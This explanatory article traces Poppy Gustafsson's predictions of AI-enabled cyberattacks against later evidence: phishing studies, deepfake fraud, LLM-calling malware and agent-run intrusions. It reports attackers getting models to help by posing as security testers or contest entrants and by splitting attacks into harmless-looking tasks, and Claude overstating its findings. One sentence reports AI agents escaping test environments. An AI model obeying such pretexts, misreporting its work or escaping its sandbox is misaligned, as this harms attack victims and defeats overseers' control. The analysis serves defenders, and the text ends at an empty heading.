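# Poppy Gustafsson's warnings about offensive AI and AI-enabled cyberattacks

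## What Gustafsson predicted, and when

Poppy Gustafsson, Baroness Gustafsson, is a British businesswoman and Labour peer. She co-founded the cybersecurity company Darktrace in 2013 and led it, at first jointly and then alone, until September 2024. From late 2016 she warned in talks and interviews that attackers would adopt artificial intelligence, and that their attacks would become more convincing, harder to detect and much easier to launch in large numbers, until human defenders could hardly keep up. AI that an attacker uses to plan, write, adapt or carry out a cyberattack is usually called offensive AI. Gustafsson proposed using AI to defend against these attacks, which is what Darktrace sold.

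### Career

Gustafsson studied mathematics at the University of Sheffield, trained as an accountant at Deloitte, and worked for the investment firm Amadeus Capital and then for Autonomy, a Cambridge software company that HP bought in 2011. According to ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, she founded Darktrace with Dave Palmer, Emily Orton, Jack Stockdale and Nicole Eagan, and became its first finance chief. In Deloitte's 2018 profile *Darktrace*, she sorted the founders into "spooks" from the British intelligence agencies MI5 and GCHQ, "geeks" from Cambridge mathematics, and herself, the accountant who had paid £15 to incorporate the company. She became Darktrace's public voice, though much of the technical detail behind the warnings came from colleagues.

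According to ICAEW, Gustafsson became chief operating officer in April 2016 and chief executive six months later. But she shared the top job with Eagan until 2020, and Darktrace's 2017 press releases call her "CEO EMEA" (Europe, the Middle East and Africa). A warning attributed to "Darktrace's CEO" in those years may therefore be Eagan's.

Gustafsson's known warnings about AI attacks all date from her time at Darktrace, which she took onto the London Stock Exchange in 2021. She stepped down on 6 September 2024, as the American private equity firm Thoma Bravo was closing a $5.3 billion takeover (Hogg, 2024, *Darktrace CEO and former Mike Lynch protégé Poppy Gustafsson steps down*). She was investment minister from 10 October 2024 to 5 September 2025, at both the Department for Business and Trade and the Treasury (UK Parliament, *Baroness Gustafsson*). She has since become a trustee of RUSI,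 a defence and security think tank in London. In a statement on her appointment, printed by BusinessCloud, she said she hoped to advance a dialogue on "emerging digital threats" but did not mention AI attacks.

### The terms

When Darktrace started, most security tools looked for signatures, which are recorded traces of known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a harmful file. The tools blocked whatever matched their list. New malicious software (malware) has no recorded signature, so it can get past them, as Ingenia's *Darktrace, an immune system for computers* explains. Darktrace instead sold anomaly detection, software that learned what was normal on a customer's network and flagged departures from it, without needing a record of past attacks. Darktrace called the learned normal behaviour of each user and device a "pattern of life". Another product, Antigena, added autonomous response,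 which interrupted a suspected attack without waiting for a person.

Phishing is sending deceptive messages in bulk in the hope that some recipients will click a link or give up a password. Spear phishing targets one person or organisation. The attacker finds out who the target's colleagues are, or which invoices are due, and writes a message to fit. This takes time, which used to limit how much spear phishing anyone could do.

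Large language models have since changed that calculation. These AI systems, trained on text, can write messages and code, and can carry out tasks on a computer when given tools. Most of the public first encountered one when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Gustafsson made the earlier half of her predictions before attackers had access to such systems.

### The warnings in date order

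Darktrace's founding argument did not depend on attackers having AI. In a November 2017 press release, Gustafsson recalled that the founders had taken the "bold stance" that threats would get inside networks or were inside already, and had expected AI to be a "game-changer" for the industry (Darktrace, 2017). In a release that May, Darktrace had quoted her on "pernicious, fast-paced attacks" that got past traditional defences. In the Deloitte profile a year later, she said that meeting the problem took "constantly evolving technologies – like AI". She does not mention attackers using AI in either the May release or the profile. She was therefore recommending AI for defence before she predicted its use in attacks, and would presumably have kept recommending it even if criminals had never used language models.

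Gustafsson made the first of these predictions in late 2016, soon after her promotion, at the technology conference TechCrunch Disrupt London. The record of it is a paraphrase in a New Stack article, *Darktrace Automates Network Security Through Machine Learning*, which says that malicious actors would "increasingly use artificial intelligence to create more sophisticated spearphishing attacks". The word "increasingly", which may be hers or the writer's, leaves open whether she thought they had already started doing so. The same article cites a similar view from a trends report for 2017 by ESET, another security vendor, which held that criminals were just as capable of using AI as the people trying to stop them. It also criticizes marketers for using phrases like "machine learning" so freely that customers could no longer sort through the hype.

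Palmer, Darktrace's director of technology, developed the spear-phishing idea further in a submission to a House of Lords committee on AI, which Hackett (2019), in *Darktrace CEO*, dates to 2018. Palmer warned that attackers could use AI to learn a person's writing style and so make a phony message more believable. He thought hackers who knew nothing about AI could learn enough within months to cause havoc. The same year he spoke in London on AI in cybercrime, and the organisers headed their clip of the talk with his line "AI-led spear phishing worries me the most". Gustafsson's statements about phishing at the time contain no comparable detail.

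Gustafsson's own fullest statement is in an interview from about 2019, TechHQ's *Poppy Gustafsson*. She said that breaking into a business had been "manual and labor-intensive" work, but AI let attackers mount advanced attacks "en masse, at the click of a button". In malware, she said, the past year had brought the "first stages", namely "advanced malware that adapts its behavior to remain undetected". She said only that "it won't be long" before "full-blown AI-powered malware in the wild", and she expected "a true cyber arms race" to follow. She ended with her strongest recommendation of defensive AI, saying attacks were becoming "too clever and stealthy to combat other than with other AIs".

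In that interview, Gustafsson said in the present tense that AI "enables" mass attacks. She said adaptive malware had already appeared, but not that AI made it adapt, and she described AI-powered malware as still to come. A reader could conclude either that AI attacks were already happening or that they were about to, and quote her accurately in support.

Others at Darktrace were similarly ambiguous about whether attackers were already using AI. Eagan told Hackett in March 2019 that she expected attackers to use AI and that there had been "early glimpses" of it. She said it would end in "a full-on war of algorithms". Another Darktrace interviewee had gone further in Information Age's *What is the backstory of Darktrace and its technology?*, describing an attack on a client in India about four months earlier. Once inside the network, by this account, the attack used AI to learn how the network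 and its users behaved and then tried to blend in. If this was right, attackers were already using something close to AI-powered malware.

In March 2020 Gustafsson spoke only conditionally about a shift to AI-enabled attacks. The Next Web's *Darktrace's co-CEO on trusting AI to fight cyberattacks on our behalf* (2020) asserted "clear evidence that hackers are using AI to intensify their attacks", without describing any. Gustafsson herself said that "if the threat vector rapidly shifts to adversaries using AI in their attacks", the whole market could change, and it would "quickly become a war of algorithms". Eagan had used the same phrase a year earlier, which suggests a company line more than two independent judgements. Gustafsson also said in the article that "we can't bring humans to a machine fight".

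These statements are compatible if the India case and the "first stages" were isolated and the "if" referred to a general shift among attackers. She may well have meant that, but she never made the distinction herself, and the looser claim, that AI attacks have already arrived, helps to sell defences against them. Her most explicit sentences are the safest basis for dating her predictions. In 2019 she described full AI-powered malware as a future development, and in 2020 she described the general shift the same way.

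ChatGPT was a year old when the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In Computer Weekly's *Darktrace CEO Poppy Gustafsson on her AI Safety Summit goals*, Gustafsson suggested that security people might look back on 2023 as the line between "pre-GenAI" and "post-GenAI", referring to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. She was sure that new AI-enabled threats would spread and put more pressure on security teams: "The novel will become the new normal." She also called herself "a massive AI advocate" and saw regulation and adoption as going together.

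Her last long statement as chief executive is an early 2024 interview on the podcast Masters of Scale, in the episode *Battling cyber attacks and deepfakes with AI*. She clearly described AI-written phishing as already happening. "We're seeing phishing emails being crafted using these tools", she said of ChatGPT and similar tools. She said the language of the emails had grown more complex, and people writing in a second language could suddenly sound natural and convincing. She was not surprised when the host, Bob Safian, brought up a finance worker in Hong Kong who had lost about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. She expected deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or face, to get easier to make and to reach people through workplace chat and calls as well as email.

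In the same interview, though, she explained mass attacks in a way that had little to do with AI. She said criminals could now rent ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and that the sellers ran helplines for their customers. These businesses adopted techniques that states had developed for a single target and used them at scale. This explains well how attacks multiply, and it complicates her earlier explanation.

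### Three predictions and how to test them

Taken together, Gustafsson's statements contain three predictions about attacks (that AI would make them targeted, adaptive and automated) and one recommendation about defence. She did not list them or attach conditions to them, so the tests that follow are a reconstruction.

Gustafsson's 2016 prediction was about targeting. It comes true if attackers in real campaigns use AI to gather facts about a person or an organisation and build a deception around those facts. A cloned voice of the victim's own manager would count, but not bulk phishing in better English, which is most of what she reported seeing in 2024. The evidence should also show that AI-written messages fool people about as often as a skilled human's do, or fool somewhat fewer people but cost so little that the attacker still comes out ahead.

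The criterion for adaptive attacks is "full-blown AI-powered malware in the wild". The natural reading is malware that uses an AI model while it runs to decide what to do next. That excludes ordinary malware written with a chatbot's help. It also excludes programs that rewrite their own code to evade signature-based detection, which virus writers have produced since around 1990 using fixed rules and no AI. "In the wild" means that somebody has used the malware against real victims, so a laboratory demonstration, which shows only that such malware is possible, does not qualify.

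A typical intrusion has several stages: the attacker finds a way in, collects passwords, moves to other machines, then steals or locks data. The degree of automation depends on how many of these stages AI carries out and how often a person has to step in. If AI does most of the work against a target while a human operator makes the main decisions, the prediction has largely come true. Attacks "en masse, at the click of a button" would require more automation, enough for one operator to hit many targets with almost no labour. Rented ransomware does not show that this has happened, because its scale comes from criminals dividing the work among themselves.

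The evidence for all three tests is limited because defenders see the email or the odd behaviour on the network, but rarely the tools behind it. A fluent email may be the work of a criminal who writes well. An intruder who blends into the background may be a patient person or a program following simple rules, so the India story is weaker evidence than it seems. Better evidence comes from malware that investigators have taken apart and found to call an AI model, from the records of AI companies whose systems attackers used, or from controlled experiments in which the researchers know who or what wrote each message.

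Gustafsson gave no date for her prediction. "It won't be long" cannot turn out false, because she would have been right whether AI-driven malware appeared in 2020 or 2030. A customer deciding in 2019 whether to buy protection would probably have taken that to mean a year or two, but she did not say so. Later evidence can show how many years the prediction took to come true, but readers have to decide whether that was long.

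The recommendation needs a different test, because it says what defenders should do. She made the stronger version to TechHQ, saying that only AI could fight the coming attacks, though she still called patching and firewalls "very important". In 2024 she made a milder claim to Safian, that companies need "a combination of approaches", with antivirus software and firewalls to stop known attacks at the edge and Darktrace behind them for whatever gets through. The milder claim could easily be true even if the stronger one is false.

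## Targeted attacks: phishing and impersonation made with AI

Phishers used to have to choose between sending many crude messages and a few good ones, because tailoring took so much time. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues prepared tailored emails by hand for four targets, spending about 23 minutes per target on research and 10 on writing. Their AI tool did both for roughly four cents an email, a price at which an attacker can send good messages in bulk.

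Dave Palmer of Darktrace gave an example of such an attack in 2016, which IT Security Guru summarised from Business Insider. Shortly before a meeting, you get an email that seems to be from a client, with a confirmation and a map. Malware wrote the email in the client's style, and the map carries a virus. The summary called this "pretty far out", at least for now. Palmer later made the same point about imitating a person's writing style in evidence to the House of Lords committee. Around 2020, Mariana Pereira, also of Darktrace, retold the story in Dark Reading's *How AI Will Supercharge Spear-Phishing*, replacing the client with a colleague and ending with a $30,000 ransom. She called the example hypothetical and then recommended Darktrace's email product.

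In Pereira's version, the malware runs on the colleague's computer and reads their correspondence, so it can mention the meeting and write from the colleague's real account. Researchers have mostly tested an easier attack, in which an outsider collects public facts about the recipient and writes as a stranger. Success in those tests supports Gustafsson's broad prediction about spear phishing, but the tests don't cover Palmer's scenario.

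### Experiments on real inboxes

Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 university students and affiliates, who had signed up for what they thought were targeted marketing emails. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of about 25. One group got an ordinary scam email, and another got an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote an individual email, which a human checked in one group but not in the other. In the group that got the ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the unchecked AI emails and 56% for the checked ones. The tool found accurate and useful information on 88% of the people it looked up, and it found the wrong person in 4% of cases.

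The tie between AI and experts is uncertain because the groups were so small that a true gap of twenty points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed. The experts also sent their whole group the same email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, which suited students but would probably have done worse with a more varied audience. Participants had agreed to receive targeted emails, so they may have clicked more readily than a criminal's victims would. Heiding and colleagues suspect that the study instead understated how often people would click, because only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity after signing up.

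In their cost model, an attacker using AI earns more per hour than a human expert even when both get the same click rate. The expected revenue from an email is the payoff from a successful fraud, times the chance of a click, times the chance that a click leads to money. They set the payoff at $136 and, in their middle estimate, the chance that a click leads to money at 2.35%. An email that 54% of people click is then worth about $1.70. An expert who needs half an hour per email makes about $3.50 an hour, while somebody running the AI tool, at a minute per email, makes about $100.

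The model's weak point is its 2.35% conversion rate. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for criminals, so they used the rate at which legitimate businesses turn clicks into sales. At their lowest estimate, 0.6%, an attacker who could earn an average American wage would make more in an ordinary job than from phishing, even with AI. They also estimated that the labour to build such a tool would cost about $16,000. At the middle rate, an attacker on Russian wages would need around 10,000 targets to recover that. The model therefore supports claims about large campaigns better than claims about a criminal with only fifty targets.

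*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) republished the earlier results from the same 101 participants in a journal, so it is not a replication. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, run as part of the university's security training. About 4% clicked on generic emails, whether a person or an AI had written them, and 10.0% clicked on emails that AI had tailored to them. But when a senior researcher wrote tailored emails to 100 of the staff, using the same kind of public information and with only seven minutes for each, 24.2% of those who received them clicked.

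In the Braunschweig study, the AI's emails were much less effective than a skilled human's, but it could get more clicks by writing more of them. Going by the study's timings, a person would write eight or nine emails in an hour and get about two clicks. The AI system, running on a single graphics processor, would write about 80 and get eight clicks, for less than $3.

A real attacker could probably have done better. The team used only small models on its own hardware, both to follow privacy rules and to model a stealthy attacker, and the university had warned staff to expect phishing tests. The team did exempt its emails from the spam filter, but this may have mattered little, since the university's filters flagged only one of 3,949 emails when exposed to the attacks.

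However, the near-tripling of the click rate overstates the effect of tailoring. Most of the people who got generic emails had no public information online, so they could not have received a tailored one. Among staff who did have some, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the email and on how much information there was. Staff with the fullest profiles were also about half as likely to click as the others, and the AI's emails to them tended to drift away from the facts in their profiles.

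Heiding and colleagues judged that three-quarters of the AI emails in a 2023 study had needed changes to be credible or relevant, but none of their own 2024 emails did. Fully automated spear phishing was therefore practical by about 2024, eight years after Gustafsson predicted that attackers would use AI for it.

### Phishing in the field

Darktrace thought it saw the change a year earlier. Max Heinemeyer, one of its executives, reported in *Cyber Security Threats* (2023) that "novel social engineering attacks" increased 135% from January to February 2023. IT Brew's *Phishers may already be using AI to improve their attacks* (2023) says the figure covered more than 3,000 customers.

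Darktrace counted emails whose meaning and sentence structure differed strongly from those of other phishing emails. Heinemeyer inferred the use of AI because ChatGPT was spreading during the same weeks. But a new gang with fluent writers, or one large campaign with an unusual script, would also raise the count. He gave no figures for the same months in earlier years, which makes it hard to rule out an ordinary fluctuation. The figure is even weaker evidence of targeting than of AI authorship, because an email can be unlike any earlier scam without containing any facts about its recipient.

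Heinemeyer's other findings are more informative. Since ChatGPT's release, the total number of email attacks on Darktrace's customers had stayed steady, but their text had become longer and more complex, and fewer relied on a malicious link. This pattern is consistent with criminals using chatbots to improve existing scams, but also with their simply having changed tactics.

Darktrace later reported a further 35% rise between September and December 2023. Techzine noted that nobody could confirm a connection with language models. Mitchell (2024) reported in *AI tools drive rapid surge in sophisticated phishing attacks, says Darktrace* that the company released phishing data alongside its half-year financial results in March 2024. That timing is a reason to want confirmation from a source that does not sell email security.

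### The Hong Kong video call

The fraud that Bob Safian raised with Gustafsson in early 2024 is stronger evidence, because investigators knew what the victim had seen. The victim worked in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a London-based design firm. In mid-January, according to the South China Morning Post, he received a message, seemingly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He then joined a video conference with what he took to be the finance chief and other colleagues. Over a week he transferred HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts in 15 payments. Fortune (2024) reported that he had put aside some initial suspicions and discovered the fraud only when he checked with the company. Police received the report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*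 (2024).

Posing as a company's boss by email is an old fraud. A cautious employee could once have checked by asking for a video call, but here the fraudsters faked the call too. This counts as a targeted attack because criminals used AI to imitate particular people the victim trusted. It happened a little over seven years after Gustafsson's London talk. It is closer to Palmer's scenario than the email experiments are, although AI is known only to have produced the faces and voices. People may well have chosen the victim and planned the transfers.

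On Masters of Scale, Safian asked Gustafsson how either of them could know that the other was real. She said Darktrace tried to look for "the outcome rather than motive". She suggested asking what behaviour a message is meant to produce, rather than trying to authenticate an image. For example, the message might create urgency or steer people towards something unusual for them or their organisation.

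This is good advice because it does not depend on finding flaws in the fake, such as spelling mistakes and strange lip movements, which disappear as the tools improve. Even a fraudster with a perfect copy of the finance chief's face has to ask somebody to move the money. In Hong Kong the request was for secret payments to several accounts. According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, the fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. An employee could have found all of that odd even if the real finance chief had been on the screen.

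Urgency is a useful warning sign, but the advice to watch for it works less well when the request is ordinary. The Braunschweig emails were mostly about topics such as conferences and collaborations, and academics routinely open links to conferences. Survey respondents who had received the tailored AI emails reported feeling little pressure to click, though only 19 people completed the survey.

Gustafsson was also describing what Darktrace's software looked for more than telling employees what to do. When Safian suggested pausing to confirm a request, Gustafsson replied that if security companies did their job properly, people shouldn't have to wonder whether they could trust her. At Arup, a check with the company exposed the fraud.

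### Whether AI raised the losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public, gave AI its own section for the first time in its report for 2025. Of more than a million complaints, 22,364 included AI-related information, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Losses in those complaints totaled $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the FBI cautioned this could be an understatement. Victims who never suspect AI will not mention it, while others may mention it when it made little difference to the fraud.

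Total reported losses were $16.6 billion in 2024, according to ASIS International, so they rose by about $4.3 billion the following year. Even if AI caused every AI-related loss and all of those losses were new, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase. Investment fraud was the largest category, at $8.6 billion, most of it in cryptocurrency. The FBI tied $632 million of the investment fraud losses to AI. Total losses had grown about fifteenfold between 2015 and 2024, and ChatGPT did not exist for about seven of those nine years. Other causes therefore did more than AI to raise the losses, unless the FBI's count misses most of the AI fraud, which is possible.

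Complaints about phishing and spoofing (posing as a trusted sender) fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 193,000 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025, according to *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026). Heiding and colleagues had pointed to the rise in complaints up to 2023 and expected AI to make the problem worse.

The fall is compatible with Gustafsson's 2016 prediction, which was about how sophisticated the messages would be, not how many people would report them. Someone who loses money to a good spear-phishing email may well report it under another category, such as business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier. That category cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3. But the fall is some evidence against the expectation that AI would bring a flood of phishing, and AI accounts for a real but so far modest share of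 the recorded damage. A second year of FBI figures will make it easier to judge how fast that share is growing.

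## Adaptive malware and automated intrusions

Gustafsson also expected AI to change what attackers did once inside a network, but her own remarks about this ran to a sentence or two. The fullest technical account is *The Next Paradigm Shift*, a 2018 Darktrace white paper by Max Heinemeyer, then the company's director of threat hunting.

### The 2018 white paper

Heinemeyer took three intrusions that Darktrace had found on customers' networks over the previous 12 months and imagined how each would have gone if the malware had used AI. In the first, an employee at a law firm fell for a spam email, and a common type of malware called Trickbot spread from that computer to more than 20 others within minutes by exploiting out-of-date software. The security team spotted it at once but couldn't contain it in time. Heinemeyer's AI version would quietly learn which administrative tools the staff used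 and at what times of day, then spread using those tools at those times. It would also work out how to make money from each machine, perhaps silently stealing information from an executive's laptop but only mining cryptocurrency on an unimportant server.

The second victim was a power and water company, where malware disguised its messages to the attacker as traffic to Microsoft's update service. An attacker usually has to guess what will look normal on somebody else's network, and Heinemeyer thought AI could find out by watching. In the third case, at a medical technology company, someone sent 15 GB of data, including patients' medical histories, to an outside server over 24 hours. Each transfer was under a megabyte, too small to set off an alarm. With AI, the thief's software could send more while the employee was on a video call and less at other times. (Heinemeyer's figures don't quite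 fit together. He counted "hundreds" of transfers, but 15 GB in pieces that small would take at least 15,000.)

Nobody is known to have used AI in any of these attacks. Heinemeyer acknowledged this, separating "what-is" from "what-will-be" and describing the AI versions as extrapolation. He called the extrapolation "entirely realistic" because sophisticated malware and AI that could understand context both existed, and somebody only had to combine them. But the medical case is an odd basis for a forecast about malware, because Darktrace found no sign of malware there and suspected an insider.

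His explanation of why attackers would want AI has held up better than his scenarios. He wrote that even governments have only a "finite number of capable hackers", and that an advanced operation needs several teams of them to run the infrastructure, research the target, move through the network and analyse what they steal. If attackers could automate the most skilled work, they could do far more of it. He also expected it to become harder for investigators to tell whether a person or a program was behind an attack.

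### Early claims and a forecast with a date

Darktrace had already suggested that such malware existed. In 2017 it told reporters about an attack in India whose malware learned as it spread and changed its methods to stay in the system. The company called these "early indicators" of AI, according to Business Standard. Nicole Eagan said the attack "used AI techniques, like trying to learn the behaviors of employees". However, the same article says the malware "stopped short" of being fully AI-driven. The Information Age interview, probably from late 2016, has no such qualification. If the two accounts concern the same attack, Darktrace's claim weakened over time.

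Neither article names the victim or includes a sample or other technical data that another company could have checked. The best evidence against the claim is Darktrace's own white paper, written a year after the India story. In it, Heinemeyer did not mention the incident and wrote of a time "when AI-driven malware becomes a reality". If Darktrace had already caught such malware, a paper on this threat was the obvious place to describe it.

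Around the end of 2019, Forrester Consulting surveyed security leaders on Darktrace's behalf. Darktrace's press release, *88% of Security Leaders Say Supercharged AI Attacks are Inevitable*, reported that almost half of the respondents expected to see AI-powered attacks within a year, and that 66% thought AI would lead to attacks "that no human could envision". The release did not give the number of respondents, and Darktrace had a commercial interest in the findings because it sold defences against such attacks.

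The one-year period in their forecast ended around the end of 2020. That November, Europol, the UN crime institute UNICRI and the security company Trend Micro published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. Deepfakes were then the best-known use of AI in attacks, according to Williams (2020) in *Cybercriminals are leveraging AI for malicious use*. Digital Watch's summary, *New report underlines malicious uses of artificial intelligence*, lists support for ransomware attacks among the things AI "could be used" for. The forecast was arguably right if a deepfake counts as an AI-powered attack. If it meant malware that uses AI against real victims, the first case Google saw came in June 2025, about four and a half years after the forecast period ended.

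### Malware that calls a language model

That case is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which covers five kinds of malware with new AI features. Google had seen three of them in real operations and considered the other two experimental.

The June case was PROMPTSTEAL, which hackers working for the Russian government used against Ukraine. It posed as an image generator. While the user made pictures, it queried a language model hosted online for commands to gather information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers.

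PROMPTSTEAL barely meets the test of using an AI model while it runs, against real victims. The requests that Google published are fixed text with no details about the particular victim, so the model had nothing to adapt to, and a programmer could have written the same commands in advance. The main advantage of using a model was presumably that the commands weren't stored in the file, where a signature-based tool could find them. QUIETVAULT, another program in real use, is a little closer to what Heinemeyer imagined. It steals software developers' login credentials and then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for other secrets. The third program, FRUITSHELL, doesn't count because its AI feature is text meant to mislead AI-based security software.

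PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program, was the closest match to the malware Gustafsson warned of, which "adapts its behavior to remain undetected". It prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it, and one version does this every hour. But its author had switched off the function that installed the new code, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the program could not yet compromise a device or network.

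Google also disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, which points to a weakness in the design. Heinemeyer expected that AI would let malware make its own decisions, so it would no longer need a connection to the attacker. PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL instead need an extra connection, to a model that someone else runs and can cut off.

Google called this kind of malware "nascent", and in February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described "early indicators" and proofs of concept. Gustafsson's prediction that "it won't be long" therefore took about six years to come true, and then only in a limited form.

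### Intrusions run by AI

AI has made a bigger difference when attackers use the model from their own computers and give it hacking tools. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude helped decide which data to take, read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 but were occasionally higher. Anthropic did not report whether anybody paid.

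A month later Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into "a handful". If a handful means four or five, about 15% of the attacks succeeded. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then scanned the targets, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

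Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. But Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so its estimate may leave out work that the operators did elsewhere. That work probably included checking Claude's results, because Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

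Several security researchers were unconvinced by Anthropic's announcement. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the attackers. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make the models do things nobody else could.

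Beaumont had the best point, because without those traces outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for nearly everything. Tentler's doubt is easier to answer. Google Threat Intelligence Group caught an attacker linked to China using a similar trick on Gemini, which refused to give details of weaknesses in a compromised system but helped once the attacker claimed to be in a hacking competition. Anthropic also disclosed that its model made things up, which it would be unlikely to do if its only aim were marketing.

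Better evidence came in July 2026, when the security company Sysdig published extracts of an attacker's code with exact times. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described what Sysdig considered the first ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. The model broke into a server through a known flaw, moved on to another organisation's production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds. Clark took this speed and the running commentary in the code as signs that no human was typing.

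"From start to finish" was too strong, though. Clark later clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the first credentials and chosen the victim, according to ITPro's *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. The model also never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

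By September 2026 Anthropic had found criminals, state groups and a lone activist running attacks through AI agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents these as its most notable cases, not typical ones. In one, suspected associates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful method with small changes for each target. This case comes closest to the attacks "en masse, at the click of a button" that Gustafsson described. However, Anthropic does not report how many of the 30 attacks succeeded, and the operator still decided what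 the agents should go after.

Most criminals who misuse AI probably use it in less dramatic ways. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a year of Anthropic's cases in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity had used AI to make attack tools, such as malware. This was the most common use, but writing malware with AI does not by itself make the malware AI-driven.

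Investigators without access to an AI company's records have to infer which actions were a person's and which were an AI's. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, describes a ransomware attack that started at a British school and spread to others. After a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu interprets this as a person choosing the tasks and a language model handling the retries. But Bitdefender never saw the attacker's computer, and it couldn't rule out a person copying text between a chatbot and the school's network. Heinemeyer predicted this confusion between human and machine in 2018.

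### Learning from inside and directing from outside

Heinemeyer mainly envisioned a self-contained program that would learn a network from inside and need no instructions. The larger change came from general language models that companies had built for other purposes and that attackers directed from outside the network. Attackers using these models didn't need special malware. The Chinese group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, and most of the code it wrote connected them to Claude.

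Even the most adaptive malware of 2026 was modified outside the victim's network. Anthropic describes a group, apparently the Russian espionage unit known as Midnight Blizzard, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it, so that it was ready for the next attack.

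This closely matches what Gustafsson described in 2019, although the malware may not have contained any AI. It fails the strict test for AI-driven malware, but that makes little difference to a defender relying on signatures, which go out of date either way. Anthropic concluded that a capable attacker could now, "at least in theory", get past such detections faster than defenders could produce them.

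Where the model runs does matter for stopping attacks. An AI company can ban an attacker's account, as Anthropic did in these cases, but a program that carried its own AI would keep going even if AI companies cut off its maker. Attackers can also get around a ban by stealing access. One of the ShinyHunters associates stole a victim's key for AI services and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks.

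AI agents have also escaped test environments at Anthropic and OpenAI and hacked other systems. ITPro noted that Claude had escaped three times. Gustafsson's warnings did not cover this danger, which has no criminal behind it.

### The official forecast for 2028

On 3 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that criminals were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware against critical infrastructure by 2028. *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) lists power stations, airports and hospitals as possible targets. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said the danger had grown because attackers could now find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, not "because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

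The attacks of 2026 mostly support Horne's view. The Sysdig case depended on old, known flaws, and the school attackers mainly used tools that come with Windows. These victims faced familiar techniques at greater speed, although two-thirds of Forrester's respondents had expected attacks beyond human imagination.

The agency's forecast is easier to check than Gustafsson's because it has a date, a target and a stated likelihood, but the meaning of "AI-powered malware" is still open to argument. Under a strict definition, the ransomware that hits a hospital would have to query an AI model while it runs. If a gang only needs to use an AI agent to operate the attack, the attack on the British schools already came close to fulfilling the forecast, except that schools are not among the targets the agency named.

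## The argument that only AI can defend against AI

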